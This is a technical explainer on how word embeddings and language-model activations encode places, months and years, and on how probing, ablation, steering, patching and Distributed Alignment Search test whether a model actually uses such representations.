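To find the source of the signal, Barenholtz correlated each city's temperature with the similarity between its GloVe vector and those of thousands of common words. Cities closer to "dengue", "cyclone" and "coconut" tended to be hotter, while those closer to "chemist", "physicist", "violinist" and "skiing" tended to be colder. So the temperature signal reflects not only weather but also which cities' names appear near words associated with European universities and concert halls. By itself, similarity to "cold" minus similarity to "warm" correlates with latitude at 0.61.

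He then ablated groups of words. For country names, he took the vectors of 68 names, found the 20 directions along which they vary most, removed those directions from every city's vector and refitted the probes. He did the same for five other categories and compared each result with the effect of removing 100 random subspaces of the same dimension. The table shows how far $R^2$ fell.

| Words whose directions he removed | Dimensions | Latitude | Longitude | Temperature |
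|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | 20 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Climate and weather | 19 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Regions and continents | 18 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| Cardinal directions | 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Economic terms | 19 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Culture and language | 20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| All six | 105 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 1.30 |

Removing the country directions lowers $R^2$ for latitude from 0.71 to 0.30. Removing all six categories lowers it to 0.27, while removing 105 random dimensions lowers it by only 0.05. Country names thus account for much of the latitude signal, and climate words for much of the temperature signal.

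Longitude, by contrast, can still be predicted with an $R^2$ of about 0.70 after all six categories are removed. Barenholtz suggests that this depends on associations between the city names themselves. Oddly, removing all six categories lowers the $R^2$ for longitude less than removing country names alone, but with about 20 test cities, differences of this size may be noise.

The ablation doesn't show whether the embeddings contain a list of countries or a map. If the vectors for "Norway", "Denmark" and "Italy" are arranged from north to south, the 20 directions that best separate country names will include a north–south direction. Removing those directions would destroy a continuous map along with the country labels.

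### Why months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why co-occurrence should produce particular shapes. Their starting point is a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry for words $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

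where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. The entry is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts.

A word embedding such as Word2Vec is approximately a compression of this table. It gives each word a vector so that the dot product of any two words' vectors is close to the table's entry for that pair. The best vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that only gets rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate for every word. An embedding with few coordinates keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

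The central assumption, *translation symmetry*, is that for words that mark points on a common scale, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the points. January would then be as strongly associated with March as June is with August. Karkada and colleagues found that this is close to true for months in English Wikipedia, and that the association falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between months.

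The consequences are easy to work out for twelve months. Suppose the association halves with every month of distance, counting both ways round the year. The values for gaps of zero to six months are then

| Gap in months, $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association, $C(d)$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Each row of the twelve-by-twelve table contains the same numbers as the row above, shifted by one place. Now give month $j$ the number $\cos(30^\circ j)$, a wave that completes one cycle in a year, and multiply the table by this list. The new number for month $i$ is the sum of all the months' numbers, each weighted by its association with month $i$. For gaps of one to five months, there is one month at distance $d$ on either side, and together they contribute

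$$C(d)\left[\cos(30^\circ(i+d)) + \cos(30^\circ(i-d))\right] = 2\,C(d)\cos(30^\circ d)\,\cos(30^\circ i)$$

This is month $i$'s own number, $\cos(30^\circ i)$, times a factor that is the same for every month. The same holds for the month itself and for the one six months away. The wave therefore comes out with its shape unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector. The argument works equally well for a sine wave and for waves with more cycles per year. For $n$ cycles, the eigenvalue is

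$$\lambda_n = C(0) + 2\sum_{d=1}^{5} C(d)\cos(30^\circ nd) + C(6)\cos(180^\circ n)$$

For one cycle per year, this is 1.00 + 2(0.434 + 0.126 + 0 − 0.033 − 0.034) − 0.03, or about 1.95. The values for all the waves are below, except the constant wave, because subtracting the average vector before looking for principal components removes it.

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance |
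|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.35 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue because it gives similar values to neighbouring months, which have the strongest associations. It comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, so the first two coordinates of month $j$ are proportional to $\cos(30^\circ j)$ and $\sin(30^\circ j)$. Plotting these coordinates places the months in order, evenly spaced around a circle. The next component goes up and down twice a year, so using it as a third axis bends the circle into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringles crisp. Karkada and colleagues find this saddle in their embeddings, and earlier researchers had reported it too.

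Circles also appear in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In a static embedding, the vector for "may" mixes the month with the verb, so May lies off the circle of months. The same happens in Gemma when the prompt is just the word, but when the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades over the layers. Gemma thus uses context to correct the position of May, which a static embedding cannot do, although the restored circle still has the shape that co-occurrence predicts.

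### Why years form a rippled curve

Unlike months, years don't wrap around, so the first and last years in the range have neighbours on only one side, and the contributions no longer pair up as they did for months. Karkada and colleagues show that the components are still waves, but their frequencies don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range of years.

If the first year is at $x = -1$, the last is at $x = 1$, and the association between two years falls off as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, then the odd-numbered components are $\sin(kx)$, where $k$ satisfies $\tan k = -\sigma k$. The even-numbered components are cosines with their average subtracted. A component with frequency $k$ has size $\sqrt{2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2k^2)}$, so components with higher frequencies are again smaller.

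For $\sigma = 1$, the first three frequencies are about 2.03, 3.29 and 4.91, which correspond to roughly two-thirds of a cycle, one cycle and one and a half cycles over the period. The first component rises through most of the period and bends back slightly at each end. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch, and the faster components add ripples.

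A probe can read the year from such a curve because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. In this example, a probe that uses only the first component predicts the year with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The second component adds nothing, since it has the same value at equal distances before and after the midpoint. Adding the third raises the $R^2$ to 0.99. Real vectors also vary for many other reasons, so actual scores are lower, but the calculation shows that a few components can be enough for a high score. It also suggests why Gurnee and Tegmark found the ordering in time among the leading principal components.

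Karkada and colleagues checked the predictions on word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 and found curves of the expected shape. The curves kink at the two world wars, where Wikipedia has unusually many articles and the symmetry breaks down. In a separate test on years from 1900, a probe's training error fell at about the rate they had derived as the number of components grew. Gemma's activations trace a similar curve with a different distortion. The model splits a year into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations.

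### Places and borders

Places are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, and the equations for them have no simple formula as a solution. Karkada and colleagues therefore built a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which the association between two states depends only on the distance between them, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, so a weighted sum of them can approximate latitude or longitude. The leading components of word embeddings and of Gemma's activations look similar to these eigenvectors.

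This is weaker evidence than they have for dates. They chose the table's two parameters by eye, judged the match visually and left out Gemma's largest component, which separates states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

Distance is also unlikely to fully explain how similar the representations of cities are. In Word2Vec, Liétard and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 between cities in the same country and 0.24 between cities in different countries. Part of that gap is due to distance, but two cities in one country also share a government, a language and a press. The symmetry theory explains a smooth map but not the effect of a border, and Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchical categories is still unexplained. A mixture of smooth waves and country membership would be consistent with the probe results for Llama-2, whose activations contain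 more than country labels but do not support an accurate map.

### Deleting the direct associations

The circle of months can form without information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set every association between two months to zero, as if the months were unrelated, and recomputed the embedding. With 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

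Other words still carry information about the order of the months. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" shows the reverse. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Words such as "coconut" and "skiing" probably carry geographic information in the same way.

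Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable, the time of year, that makes each seasonal word more or less likely. The association between two such words then depends only on how far apart their seasons are, so the symmetry follows from the model instead of being assumed. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion changes only 144 entries regardless of vocabulary size. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros exactly, but one with fewer dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns, which put the months back in a circle.

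In contrast, the earlier paper *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional co-occurrence models could reproduce a map only when the city names occurred together directly, though an instance-based model did not depend on how often they did. The two findings may be compatible if the cities in that experiment shared few other words that indicated their region.

### A property of text or a world model

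Barenholtz argues from the embedding results that a probe's success cannot by itself establish a "representational move beyond text". This seems right, because a probe can predict latitude from GloVe, which has no layers and no context, with an $R^2$ of about 0.7, and under the symmetry theory a probe should score well whenever association declines smoothly with distance. Evidence of something more would require a language model to beat such baselines on the same items, or to show finer resolution or better generalisation than co-occurrence can provide.

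But this doesn't show that Llama-2 lacks a world model, and Barenholtz doesn't claim that it does. A model trained on text can only learn about the world from text. In the deletion experiment, the embedding recovered associations that had been removed from its data, because it had compressed the co-occurrence patterns of many words into something close to the time of year. This offers some support for the idea of a world model, since inferring a hidden cause from its effects is part of what people mean by modelling the world.

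A static embedding cannot act on this structure. It produces no answers, so when Barenholtz ablates country names, he can measure only whether a new probe still finds the latitude. A language model has later layers that might compute with the same circle or curve. Karkada and colleagues think that models do so, and cite work on circular representations in modular addition. Their own theory concerns only where the geometry comes from, so it would hold whether or not the circle of months affects a model's output.

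## How researchers test whether a subspace is used

Researchers test whether a model's later layers compute with a circle of months or a curve of years by changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. Changing the activation only along the direction that a probe found can miss a quantity the model uses, because a probe can read the quantity almost perfectly along a direction that barely affects the answer.

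### A year stored twice

An invented example with two numbers per activation shows how. Let $z$ be a song's release year, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The activation holds two noisy copies of it:

$$x_1 = z + e_1 \qquad\qquad x_2 = z + e_2$$

The noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, so $x_1$ is the precise axis and $x_2$ is the noisy axis. The model's answer is $x_2$, so it uses only the noisy axis.

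A probe with no ridge penalty has the weights

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}c = \begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 1\\ 1 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.95\\ 0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariance of the two numbers, and $c$ holds their covariances with the year. The probe favours the precise axis by 25 to 1 because the noise there has one twenty-fifth of the variance. It reaches an $R^2$ of 0.99. Its direction is about 2 degrees from the precise axis and 88 degrees from the noisy one, although the noisy axis alone would give an $R^2$ of 0.80.

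Here is what various interventions do to a song with $z = 1$ and no noise:

| Intervention | Model's answer | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ablate the precise axis | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Ablate the noisy axis | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Ablate the probe's direction | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Add 1 along the precise axis | 1.00 | 1.94 |
| Add 1 along the noisy axis | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| Add 1 along the probe's direction | 1.04 | 1.94 |

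Ablating the noisy axis makes the model answer 0, the average year, for every song, although the probe still predicts the year almost perfectly. This shows that the model uses the year. Someone who tested only the probe's direction would see the answer change by 0.04 and might conclude that the model does not use it.

Fadnavis and colleagues argue that one should generally expect this mismatch. The probe's direction depends on how the activations vary with the quantity, while the direction the model uses depends on how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. The later layers' weights determine that sensitivity, and nothing in training obviously forces the two directions to match.

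A ridge penalty narrows the gap in this example. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per training item, the weights are proportional to $0.25 + \lambda$ and $0.01 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the probe is 51 degrees from the noisy axis, and its $R^2$ is still 0.85. This may help explain the claim in *Pretty Linear Liars* that probes without a penalty favour features that behave badly under intervention.

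### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe's accuracy comes from the activations or from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They measure the gap

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on real labels} - \text{score on random labels}$$

A large gap between the probe's real and control scores suggests that the activations contain the property in a form the probe can generalise from. The comparison is informative when the same words recur in training and testing, as they do in grammatical tagging. In a list where each city occurs once, no probe could predict a random label for an unseen city, so a low control score is little evidence about the probe.

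In the two-axis example, both axes pass the control task, because a probe trained on shuffled years would score about zero on either. The control task doesn't show that the model uses only one of them, so researchers have to intervene to find that out.

### Erasing a quantity

The basic form of ablation subtracts an activation's projection onto a subspace:

$$x' = x - U^{T}Ux$$

The rows of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues built on this to test whether a model uses a property, a method they called amnesic probing. They erase the information about the property that a probe can detect, let the model finish its computation, and compare its predictions with the originals. If the predictions get worse, the model may have been using the property.

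Removing one direction is rarely enough to erase a property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a probe, removes its direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. In the two-axis example, the new probe after one round still has an $R^2$ of 0.79. A second round removes that too, but leaves nothing of the activation. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so INLP can run for many more rounds before this happens, but each round also removes any other information along the deleted direction.

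LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases everything a linear probe can read in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. For a single quantity, it computes

$$x' = x - c\,\frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot c}$$

where $w$ and $c$ are the probe's weights and the covariances from before, and $\mu$ is the mean activation. It takes the probe's reading and subtracts it along $c$, the direction in which activations shift as the quantity changes. In the example $c = (1, 1)$, so LEACE subtracts the same amount from both axes. The model's answer becomes $0.96(e_2 - e_1)$, which contains no trace of the year. LEACE thus detects a dependence that ablating the probe's direction missed.

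Erasing a property can make a model's answers worse even if the model doesn't use that property, because erasure also removes part of any property correlated with it. For example, if a model dates songs by their style, and style correlates with the year, erasing the year also erases part of the style. If the answers don't change, the model may still use the property, because INLP and LEACE remove only what a linear probe can read at one place, and the model may represent the property in a nonlinear form or at another token.

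A model may also use one axis as a backup for the other. For example, a later component might answer from the noisy axis but switch to the precise axis whenever the noisy one is blank. Ablating either axis alone would then leave the answer roughly right, and only ablating both would show that the model depends on the year. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that real models contain such components. Some attention heads in GPT-2 normally do little but take over when a researcher ablates others.

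### Steering

Steering adds a vector instead of removing one:

$$x' = x + \lambda \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If $\hat{v}$ encodes the year and the model uses it, a positive $\lambda$ should shift the model's answers to later years, a negative $\lambda$ should shift them to earlier years, and a larger $|\lambda|$ should shift them further. This prediction is more specific than the one for erasure, because general damage to the model is unlikely to shift the answers by the predicted number of years. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes reading a variable and then steering with it as a strictly stronger test than doing either alone.

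When steering has no effect, the direction may be wrong, as the probe's was in the example, or the push may be too small. A push can also be too large. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Such activations may never occur when the model reads text, so the response to them may reveal little about how the model normally works.

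### Activation patching

Patching replaces an activation with one from another real run, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an arbitrary strength. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Colosseum is in" but replace one component's activation with its activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model answers "Paris", that component carries enough information to determine the answer.

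Patching along a single direction $v$ of length 1 replaces only the projection onto it:

$$x'_B = x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$$

In the two-axis example, patching the noisy axis from one song into another gives exactly the first song's answer, while patching the precise axis does not change the answer.

Patching part of one natural activation into another can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Combining January's first coordinate with April's second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The reverse patch gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any month. Researchers should therefore patch the whole plane. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce unnatural activations unless the natural ones form a box whose sides line up with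 the axes.

They also measured the effect for three common methods, and in each case the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other. This does not invalidate the experiments. The unnatural part is harmless to claims about the model's output if the next layer's weights turn it into zero. But if the unnatural activation triggers a pathway that is inactive on ordinary text, the model may give exactly the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues propose penalising unnatural activations when training patches. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy.

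### Distributed Alignment Search

Patching requires a subspace to patch. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds one by training it on the intended effect of a swap. Suppose the question is how many days there are from 15 March to 22 June, and the answer is 99. A second question, the source, has 1 March as its start date. If a subspace encodes the start date, then copying its contents from the source question into the original should change the answer to 113. The swapped activation is

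$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{target}} + U^{T}U\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{target}})$$

DAS keeps the model fixed and adjusts $U$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p\,(a_i \mid \hat{x}_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the answer that the $i$-th swap should produce, such as 113. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the model gives the intended answer.

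A high score shows that the subspace can control the answer in the way the hypothesis predicts, which is much stronger evidence than a loss of accuracy. A low score may mean that the model uses no such variable, or that the variable is in another layer, is at another token, or takes up more dimensions than $U$ has.

A search can succeed without isolating the part of the activation that the model uses. Suppose the target in the two-axis example is the source song's true year. Swapping the noisy axis produces that year plus noise with a variance of 0.25. Swapping along the diagonal between the two axes shifts both by the average of their differences, which partly cancels the noise and reduces the variance to 0.13. DAS would therefore choose the diagonal, which is 45 degrees from the axis the model uses and includes a component that has no effect on the answer by itself.

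DAS can also overfit a small set of prompts because it has many parameters to fit. For example, a four-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional activation has 9,200 free parameters. Makelov and colleagues found this overfitting when they trained DAS on sentences with only a few names. Fadnavis and colleagues use the name "DAS" for a method that trains the subspace by ablating it instead of swapping its values. Ablation can show that a calculation depends on the subspace, but not that putting in another date would produce that date's answer.

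### The dispute over dormant pathways

In the two-axis example, the diagonal at least includes the axis the model uses. Makelov and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a patch controls the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

Their toy network has three hidden units and copies a number $x$ to its output. The hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

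Now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out $h_3$. The patched activation is

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ would give the same result. The patch has used the difference between the inputs in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one.

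Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads pass on information about which name came first, and that the feedforward block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for the order of the names, once in that block's hidden activations and once in the residual stream. The table shows what share of the gap between the two names' scores each patch removed on average, and how often it changed the model's prediction.

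| What they patched | Gap removed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feedforward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feedforward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

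The block turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from everything that follows. Removing the disconnected part of the DAS direction should make no difference if the block really uses that direction, but most of the effect disappears. Patching the whole block does nothing useful either. Makelov and colleagues call the direction an illusion. In the residual stream, by contrast, the effect survives. (There they define "disconnected" relative to three attention heads that are known to matter for the task.)

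Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. (They are a different group from Wu, Zhao and Chen, who probed 17 models for city coordinates.) They apply the same test to $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction in the toy network that both sides regard as correct. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, achieving only 20% of the intended change, so the correct direction fails the test.

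By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. These numbers depend on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives exactly 5 for both directions, and the test cannot distinguish them. The objection holds for the toy network either way, but it is weaker for GPT-2. The toy network has a single output, so the connected part of every direction points the same way, whereas the GPT-2 block has 768 outputs and the test clearly separated the two DAS directions.

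Wu and colleagues also argue that DAS found no effect in the feedforward block that needs explaining. The patch changed only 4.2% of predictions, on a task where GPT-2 is right over 90% of the time, while successful applications of DAS often reach about 85%. They add that halving the gap between two scores can have a trivial effect, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The effect would be larger in this case, because GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and closing 46.7% of the gap would lower the odds to roughly 6 to 1. As for the few changed predictions, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so patching one need not change the prediction.

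The deeper disagreement is about what counts as the model's real mechanism. The feedforward block might contain two subspaces that both encode the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. If so, a patch that separates them would reveal real structure, which Wu and colleagues would find interesting. Makelov and colleagues think such subspaces are unlikely, mainly because they found an even more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. This seems a strong reply, since random weights cannot contain a learned mechanism for the task.

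The two groups agree more about practice. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also got about 4% in the feedforward block and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream because every update at a token passes through it, so none can bypass the patch. They also tested on different names and sentence templates from those used in training. In their factual-recall experiments, however, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only insert one particular answer.

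### How reliable the interventions are

An intervention on the year should change the encoded year fully and leave everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both with validation probes, separate probes that they train on different data from the ones used to intervene. *Completeness* compares the probe's output after the intervention, $\hat{P}$, with the output it should give, $P^*$. *Selectivity* compares its output for some other property before and after, $Q$ and $\hat{Q}$. *Reliability* combines the two:

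$$C = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*) \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat{Q}, Q)}{m} \qquad R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest value $\delta$ can take for the original output. Completeness for erasure is rescaled similarly. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

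Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between singular and plural verbs in sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the distracting noun, "keys". These are four of the methods in the last layer, each at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
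|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation to the other value's side of INLP's boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Adjusts the activation to fool a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Erases the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but does far better. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. Changing singular to plural produces an activation like that of a real sentence, with "boys" instead of "boy", but erasing number does not, because every subject in English has a number. The validation probes were not trained on activations without number, so their output for them may be unreliable, which may partly explain INLP's low score.

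FGSM and similar methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More powerful interventions caused more damage to the other property. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this trade-off for causal probing in general. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small Pythia model, where its new method had perfect completeness.

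These scores can mislead because they rely on a probe to measure whether the intervention worked. In the two-axis example, a validation probe would also rely on the precise axis. Changing the year along that axis would score as almost complete, even though the model's answer stayed the same. A researcher who trusted the score would take the unchanged answer as good evidence that the model does not use the year.

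### Why random subspaces are nearly orthogonal

Researchers also compare subspaces by the angle between them. In the two-axis example, the probe was 88 degrees from the axis in use. That angle is unusual in a plane, where a random line would typically be about 45 degrees away, but it is typical for random directions in a large model.

To see why, take a random direction of length 1 in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and none is special, so each averages $1/d$. A fixed subspace spanned by $k$ of the axes therefore contains $k/d$ of the squared length on average. This share is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and the subspace, which gives a typical angle of

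$$\theta \approx \arccos\sqrt{k/d}$$

The same formula describes the principal angles between two random $k$-dimensional subspaces.

| Dimensions of the activation, $d$ | Typical angle for $k = 2$ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 71.6° |
| 200 | 84.3° |
| 2,304 (Gemma 2 2B) | 88.3° |
| 8,192 (Llama-2-70B) | 89.1° |

An angle of 88 degrees between a probe's plane and a plane found by DAS in Gemma 2 2B means that the probe's plane came no closer to the DAS plane than a random plane would. It doesn't mean that the model keeps the two planes separate. Fadnavis and colleagues note that even a right angle doesn't show that the probe's plane has no effect, since it might influence the output by another route. Researchers therefore need to run an intervention as well as measure the angle.

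By the same formula, removing four random dimensions out of 2,304 deletes on average 0.17% of the activation's variance, which will rarely affect anything. This makes a random subspace a weak control, because removing almost any direction along which activations vary a lot will do more damage, whatever that direction encodes.

### Readable throughout training, rarely steerable

If models learn to encode a quantity before they learn to use it, probing should start to work earlier in training than steering does. Xun (2026) tested this in *Lagged Coupling* on six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points from step 1,000 of training to step 143,000. The tasks were narrow contrasts between possible answers and did not involve dates or places.

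Xun measured how well a probe, and separately the model's own answer scores, could distinguish the two classes in each task. On the scale used, AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xun then steered along the probe's direction and compared the average effect $e$ on the right answer's score, relative to its strongest rival, with the effects of random vectors of the same length:

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

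The probes scored at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onward. The models' own answers improved slowly, from 0.524 to 0.909 in the largest model. Steering was indistinguishable from random ($|z| < 2$) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It was harmful in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helpful in one, the largest model at step 8,000. That benefit was gone by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would cross the threshold by chance, so the one helpful result is probably best ignored, as Xun largely does.

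The paper's subtitle says that representations "Become Readable Before They Become Causal". The results support only the claim that they become readable, because steering never worked reliably, even in the fully trained models. The same pattern would appear without any delay in learning if, as in the two-axis example, the model never used the probe's direction.

The size of the push also makes the results harder to interpret. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 is about 26 times the normal size at step 1,000 but less than half of it at the end, so the early harm may come from pushing activations far outside their normal range. Xun tried several strengths and found no response at any of them wherever steering had failed. But the effects were tiny everywhere, at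 most 0.016 in score, which is less than the typical effect of a random vector in the two largest models.

Xun's replication on two models from another open family, OLMo-2, found similar but smaller effects, and Xun rates it "weak" under rules fixed in advance. Overall, the study is a useful warning against steering with probe directions, but weak evidence about when models begin to use what they encode. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which also follows Pythia through training, leaves open how the directions for a task become coupled to the output late in training.

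### What a convincing test needs

In a good test, the researcher specifies in advance which answer should appear. After a swap of start dates, the model should output 113, and the researcher should report how often it does and how often the answer changes from 99 to something other than 113. Steering in opposite directions should move the answers in opposite directions, and stronger steering should move them further.

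The test also needs several baselines. The minimum is to remove random subspaces of equal dimension, and Fadnavis and colleagues use at least 25 for each comparison. Random subspaces carry little variance, so a stricter baseline would remove a subspace that carries as much variance as the one under test, or one that encodes an unrelated quantity. Researchers can also test a model with random weights. Fadnavis and colleagues could read calendar dates from an untrained Pythia model with an $R^2$ of 0.956, so that score cannot reflect anything the model had learned.

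A fitted subspace should work on names and wordings that were not used to fit it. Intervening on it should not impair the model's performance on unrelated tasks, and the altered activations should stay about as close to natural ones as natural ones are to each other.

After a null result, the researcher should show that some other intervention at the same layer and token does change the answer, since otherwise the method may be too weak to detect an effect there. Because the model may have backups, it is also worth simultaneously ablating all the places where a probe can read the quantity before concluding that the model does not use it.

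## Places and years: interventions that change a model's answers

Several researchers have changed a model's answers about places or years by editing its activations. Most of these experiments concern recalled facts, such as Karl Popper's year of birth. The best shift the answer in a predicted direction, and some show roughly where in the model an edit must be made to work. They provide much less evidence about whether the model depends on the edited directions when it answers normally.

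### Single neurons

A neuron in a feedforward block has input weights, which determine how strongly an activation switches it on, and output weights, which form the vector it adds to the residual stream. Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as one of their probes. Some of these neurons are fairly good probes themselves. Neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7B model has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The model learned this neuron's weights only from next-token prediction, so the researchers cannot have put the dates into it, although they used a trained probe to pick it out of roughly 350,000 neurons.

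They then tested whether the neuron affects the model's answers. Each prompt gave a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They set the neuron to the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book.

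Three works is a small sample, and the comparison neurons, the first nine in the same layer, may have little influence on any prediction. A more basic limitation is that Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the neuron's activation at the final "19" as well as at the title. At the "19", the neuron adds its output directly to the activation from which the model predicts the next digit. So the experiment shows that the neuron can influence the choice of decade, but not that a year encoded at the title does.

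In a second experiment, they ran Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about places, songs, films and books, with one neuron set to zero throughout. For each of four neurons, they listed the ten predictions whose loss rose most. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so an increase of 2.1 means this probability fell to about an eighth of its normal value.

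| Neuron | Largest increase in loss | Correct tokens in the ten worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Space, layer 20, number 7573 | 2.11 | Seven climate codes, two temperatures, one month |
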